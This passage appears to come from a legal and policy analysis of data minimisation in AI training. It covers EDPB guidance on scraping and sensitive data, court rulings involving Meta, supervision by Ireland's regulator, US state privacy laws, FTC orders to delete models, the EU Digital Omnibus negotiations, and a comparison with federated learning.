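A format filter would catch a telephone number in a forum post but miss the sentence "my neighbour at number 12 is back in the clinic", which reveals more. A program would have to interpret that sentence to recognise that it contains personal information.

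Excluding sites that oppose scraping reduces the amount of data, but it has more to do with what people can expect than with whether the data is necessary. A site's objection does not make its text less useful, but someone who posts on a site that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training cannot reasonably expect a developer to train a model on the post. The EDPB considers such expectations when it weighs developers' interests against those of the people concerned.

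For the necessity test, the EDPB says that narrowing the scraping criteria, rather than scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial", but it does not require this in every case. It also does not ask developers to measure how a model's performance changes as they remove data, although these measurements would help an authority decide whether a wide collection was necessary.

Further measures can shift the balance of interests in a developer's favour. A developer might limit collection to certain time periods, leave out pages behind a login, remove duplicates to reduce memorisation, or keep a list that people can join to object before it collects their data. In one EDPB example, a company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, with no protection against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. In another, a developer of a text model generally can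 if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public and takes measures against memorisation and harmful output, among other safeguards.

### Sensitive data that arrives by accident

Health information, political opinions and other special categories of personal data are harder to deal with because Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing them unless an exemption applies. A developer that scrapes billions of pages will collect some of this data however carefully it filters.

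The EDPB bases part of its draft on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine operator within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant acting when someone asked it to remove a link. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to a developer that collects sensitive data only incidentally, but not as a general exemption. The developer has to show that its activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways and that it could not reliably have identified the data in advance. It must also filter during collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, make the model resistant to data extraction and monitor its output.

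The comparison is imperfect because a search engine can stop showing a link, whereas the EDPB notes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The EDPB suggests that developers use output filters for now and consider unlearning if the technique becomes reliable.

### The Court of Justice on unlimited use

The Court of Justice applied the minimisation principle directly to a large platform in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided on 4 October 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had objected to Facebook personalising advertising with data from his activity on the platform and from other websites and apps.

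The Court held that Article 5(1)(c) bars a social network from combining and analysing, for targeted advertising, all the personal data it has obtained, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. A company therefore has to decide how long to use the data and which types to leave out, even if all of it is relevant to the purpose it has named.

The judgment interprets a provision that also applies to AI training, although the case was about advertising. Its time limit on data use is particularly relevant when companies train on old posts. In September 2025 LinkedIn announced that on 3 November it would start training AI models on the profiles and public posts of European members who had not opted out. The Dutch data protection authority warned that the data went back as far as 2003. LinkedIn limited the types of data by excluding private messages, but a developer that uses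 two decades of posts would also have to explain why more recent ones are not enough.

A developer could reply that advertising requires a profile of each person, while training extracts patterns that many people share. This difference reduces the effect on any one person if the model does not memorise the data, but the developer must still justify the period and the types of data.

### The Cologne ruling on Meta's training

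A German court accepted large-scale training seven months later. Meta planned to start training its AI on 27 May 2025, using public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users, and a consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent order to stop it. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the order on 23 May.

The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive way to pursue it. It had no doubt that training requires large amounts of data, which nobody could anonymise completely and reliably. It gave weight to Meta's plans to use only posts that search engines could also find and to leave direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, out of the training data. Users could also object or make their posts private.

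The court applied the stricter standard for alternatives, under which a less intrusive method must be equally effective. It examined the evidence only briefly, as is usual in urgent proceedings, and its decision does not bind courts elsewhere. It found that training needs large amounts of data, but did not establish how much Meta needed. A court with more time could ask for a learning curve, which shows how a model's performance changes with the amount of training data.

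Ireland's regulator had also been negotiating with Meta, and in the same month it reported that the company had improved its notices and objection form. Meta had taken steps to remove identifiers and to filter its training data and the model's output.

### Supervision in Ireland

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is their main supervisor under the GDPR. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI*, a deputy commissioner said in May that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's contacts with companies, and that most of those concern generative AI.

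The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss products with the regulator before launch, so it can ask for changes before any processing begins. This timing suits minimisation because a company that never collects data does not have to remove it from a model later.

The Data Protection Commission's *DPC AI Insights Report* is the published summary of a report that has a chapter on minimisation. It lists minimisation among the areas in which the regulator "secured significant improvements". Most of the regulator's work on AI ended in recommendations, though it can intervene urgently. The summary does not include how much less data companies used as a result, so outsiders cannot judge from it how large the improvements were.

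The Data Protection Commission took a firmer line in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December. People can connect an AI agent, which carries out tasks for them, to their email and messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from those private messages, but have now committed not to. The regulator called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it does not comply with the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about health information and other special categories of personal data.

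The statement is about the kind of data and the people it affects. Someone who writes to a friend may not know that the friend has connected an agent, and so has no chance to object. The statement does not mention minimisation or rely on the amount of data.

This reasoning could also cause difficulties for federated keyboards, which learn from private messages. They learn mainly from what their own users type, however, and the provider does not receive readable text. The statement is about data that companies extract from messaging services, so it does not settle whether training on the phone is lawful. But its wording is broad, and a keyboard provider would have to explain why keeping the messages on the phone, or encrypting them before upload, makes enough of a difference.

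### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state laws use different standards to judge whether data is excessive. California judges it against the purpose of collection or another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Since January 2026, its regulations have also required businesses to complete a risk assessment before using personal information to train certain systems, such as facial recognition, and to identify the minimum information they need.

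Sixteen other states that CIPL lists, including Texas and Virginia, limit collection to what is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has disclosed to consumers. A company can therefore widen the limit by disclosing a wider purpose, for example by telling people that it collects messages "to develop AI models".

Maryland's law is stricter. It took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' processing since April 2026. According to CIPL, a company may collect only the data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested. Sensitive data, such as health information, must be strictly necessary for that purpose.

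Suppose a keyboard company wants to train on its customers' messages. In Texas it could disclose the plan and argue that the messages are reasonably necessary for it. In Maryland it would have to connect the collection to the keyboard the customer asked for. It might be able to do that for the keyboard's own word predictor, but probably not for an unrelated chatbot. CIPL noted in December 2025 that Congress and other states had considered Maryland's stricter standard and so far rejected it.

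### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices and specific laws, such as the one on children's privacy. In some settlements, it has required companies to delete data and the models they built from it.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their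 parents' permission.

A 2023 case against Amazon concerned the claim that training requires long retention. The FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default and had failed to honour some parents' deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain data and stop improving its products with recordings that people had asked it to delete. By then, Amazon researchers had described a way to keep a speech recogniser up to date while deleting audio within ten minutes, though their starting model depended on a large archive.

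FTC administrative orders normally last 20 years, so Everalbum's would run until 2041, but the agency can reopen them sooner. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in a case about fake reviews rather than data. All three companies with deletion orders settled, so the courts have not decided how far the FTC can go in requiring a company to destroy a model.

Model deletion takes away what a company gained by breaking the rules. Under the EDPB's opinion, a company that trained a model unlawfully could keep using it if the model was anonymous and no authority had ordered its deletion. An Everalbum-style order makes no exception for anonymous models. It also avoids the technical problem of unlearning, but it destroys what the model learned from data the company was entitled to use.

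### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change its rules on training AI with personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. A new Article 88c would state that developers can rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. The Commission's text also called for safeguards, including an unconditional right to object and minimisation during source selection, training and testing. A separate exemption would cover small amounts of sensitive data that remain in a dataset despite efforts to avoid them.

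The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first rejected Article 88c in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By September, the Council's draft mentioned legitimate interests only in a recital. Industry groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that this did not give businesses enough certainty and that countries might interpret the recital differently.

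On 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) that restored the article as Article 88bis. The article would allow developers to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest under the existing Article 6(1)(f), without asking for consent (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already do this, but its legality has been disputed.

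The Commission wanted the Digital Omnibus to take some pseudonymised data outside the GDPR, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The EDPB and EDPS warned in February that the package would narrow the scope of data protection, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*. The Council would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

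None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. The part of the package that postponed AI Act deadlines passed separately and has been in force since July.

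Schrems's organisation, noyb, reads the new article as making AI processing automatically lawful. In *AI* (2026), its statement on the Council's vote, noyb argues that companies would no longer have to show that their interests outweigh people's rights. It adds that the safeguards the Council mentions, in Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, would apply anyway.

Cornelißen's description allows a narrower reading, in which the article only confirms that AI training can rest on Article 6(1)(f). Developers would then still have to show necessity and weigh the interests on each side. The two readings differ less on minimisation, because the GDPR requires necessity under Article 5(1)(c) as well as for relying on legitimate interests. Even if noyb is right about legitimate interests, Article 5(1)(c) would continue to limit what data developers may use, unless the final law changes it as well. But the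 Commission's draft explicitly required AI developers to minimise data when choosing sources, and according to noyb the Council's version contains no comparable requirement.

### The dispute over scale

CIPL makes the industry's case in more detail. It argues that authorities should apply minimisation flexibly because foundation models need large, varied datasets and developers often learn which data matters only during testing. Old patient records, for example, might later reveal early signs of a disease. CIPL also wants developers to be able to keep training data to correct bias and improve security.

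According to CIPL, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein say that using large datasets to prevent harmful bias does not violate minimisation. CIPL gives the example of a hiring tool whose developer may need data on applicants' race and gender to ensure it treats them fairly. The AI Act also requires representative datasets for high-risk systems.

This supports collecting particular data for a particular test or correction more than it supports collecting everything, because a larger collection with the same imbalances may barely improve results for a minority. The EDPB's condition that no other data can do the job is also stricter than CIPL's view that developers may process additional data if the benefits outweigh the risks.

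The argument that data may prove useful later is weaker still. It applies to any data, so a regulator that accepted it could not call any data unnecessary. CIPL partly addresses this problem itself with a five-step test. A developer would define how it measures success, explain why less intrusive methods are not enough, test how a smaller dataset affects the results, limit retention and review its decisions. The test includes checking whether improvements level off as the developer collects more data, which a learning curve can show. A developer that published its answers would give a regulator more information than most current guidance requires.

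Schrems objects mainly to who decides. In September he warned, according to the Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), that AI companies would be free to use everything people have ever entered into digital systems. After the Council's vote, he called the change a "digital expropriation". noyb points out that the change would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and chats they wrote decades ago. It also disputes the economic argument, since most European companies have neither the data nor the capital to compete with the American companies that would benefit most.

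These objections would remain even if a developer proved it needed every record. Minimisation limits the data to what the purpose requires, but it does not give people a say in the purpose. Their say depends on the legal basis and the right to object, so it matters whether that right becomes unconditional or stays as it is in Article 21.

### Comparison with federated learning

Some of the measures that authorities ask of central developers resemble parts of federated learning, and others have no close equivalent.

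| Measure for central training | Closest counterpart in federated learning | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Precise collection criteria | Focused updates | An update limits what leaves the phone, not how many messages the phone processes |
| Excluding sources and categories | Filters on the phone | The provider cannot inspect what the filter missed |
| Removing names and other identifiers | Discarding device identifiers on arrival | In both cases the content may still identify someone |
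| Deleting unnecessary data promptly | Deleting each update after use | A central developer often keeps the data it considers necessary |
| Letting people object before collection | A setting on the phone | A scraper must first match an objection to the right pages |
| Synthetic data | Synthetic text for early training | Little difference |
| Publishing a list of sources | Publishing access policies, in systems with trusted hardware | A policy describes the computation, not where the text came from |
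| Monitoring and filtering a model's output | None during training | Both kinds of developer can do this once the model is in use |

Early aggregation is missing from the first column. The EDPB's draft does not call for scrapers to combine people's data into totals before training, which would be hard because a language model learns from the order of words in individual texts. A central developer adds up the gradients from many texts at each training step but still holds the texts. Federated learning can aggregate early because each phone has already turned its text into an update.

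Federated learning is one of the possible measures. CIPL recommends it "where possible" to avoid centralising personal data, and says that the CNIL considers it promising but warns of its computing costs and limited maturity. How realistic it is depends on where the data starts. Keyboard messages and hospital records are already held by a client that can compute an update, so a developer that copies them to a central server has to explain why it needs to. A public forum post from 2009 is probably not stored on its author's phone, so a model can't be trained on it there. For such data, a developer has to minimise by choosing what to collect.
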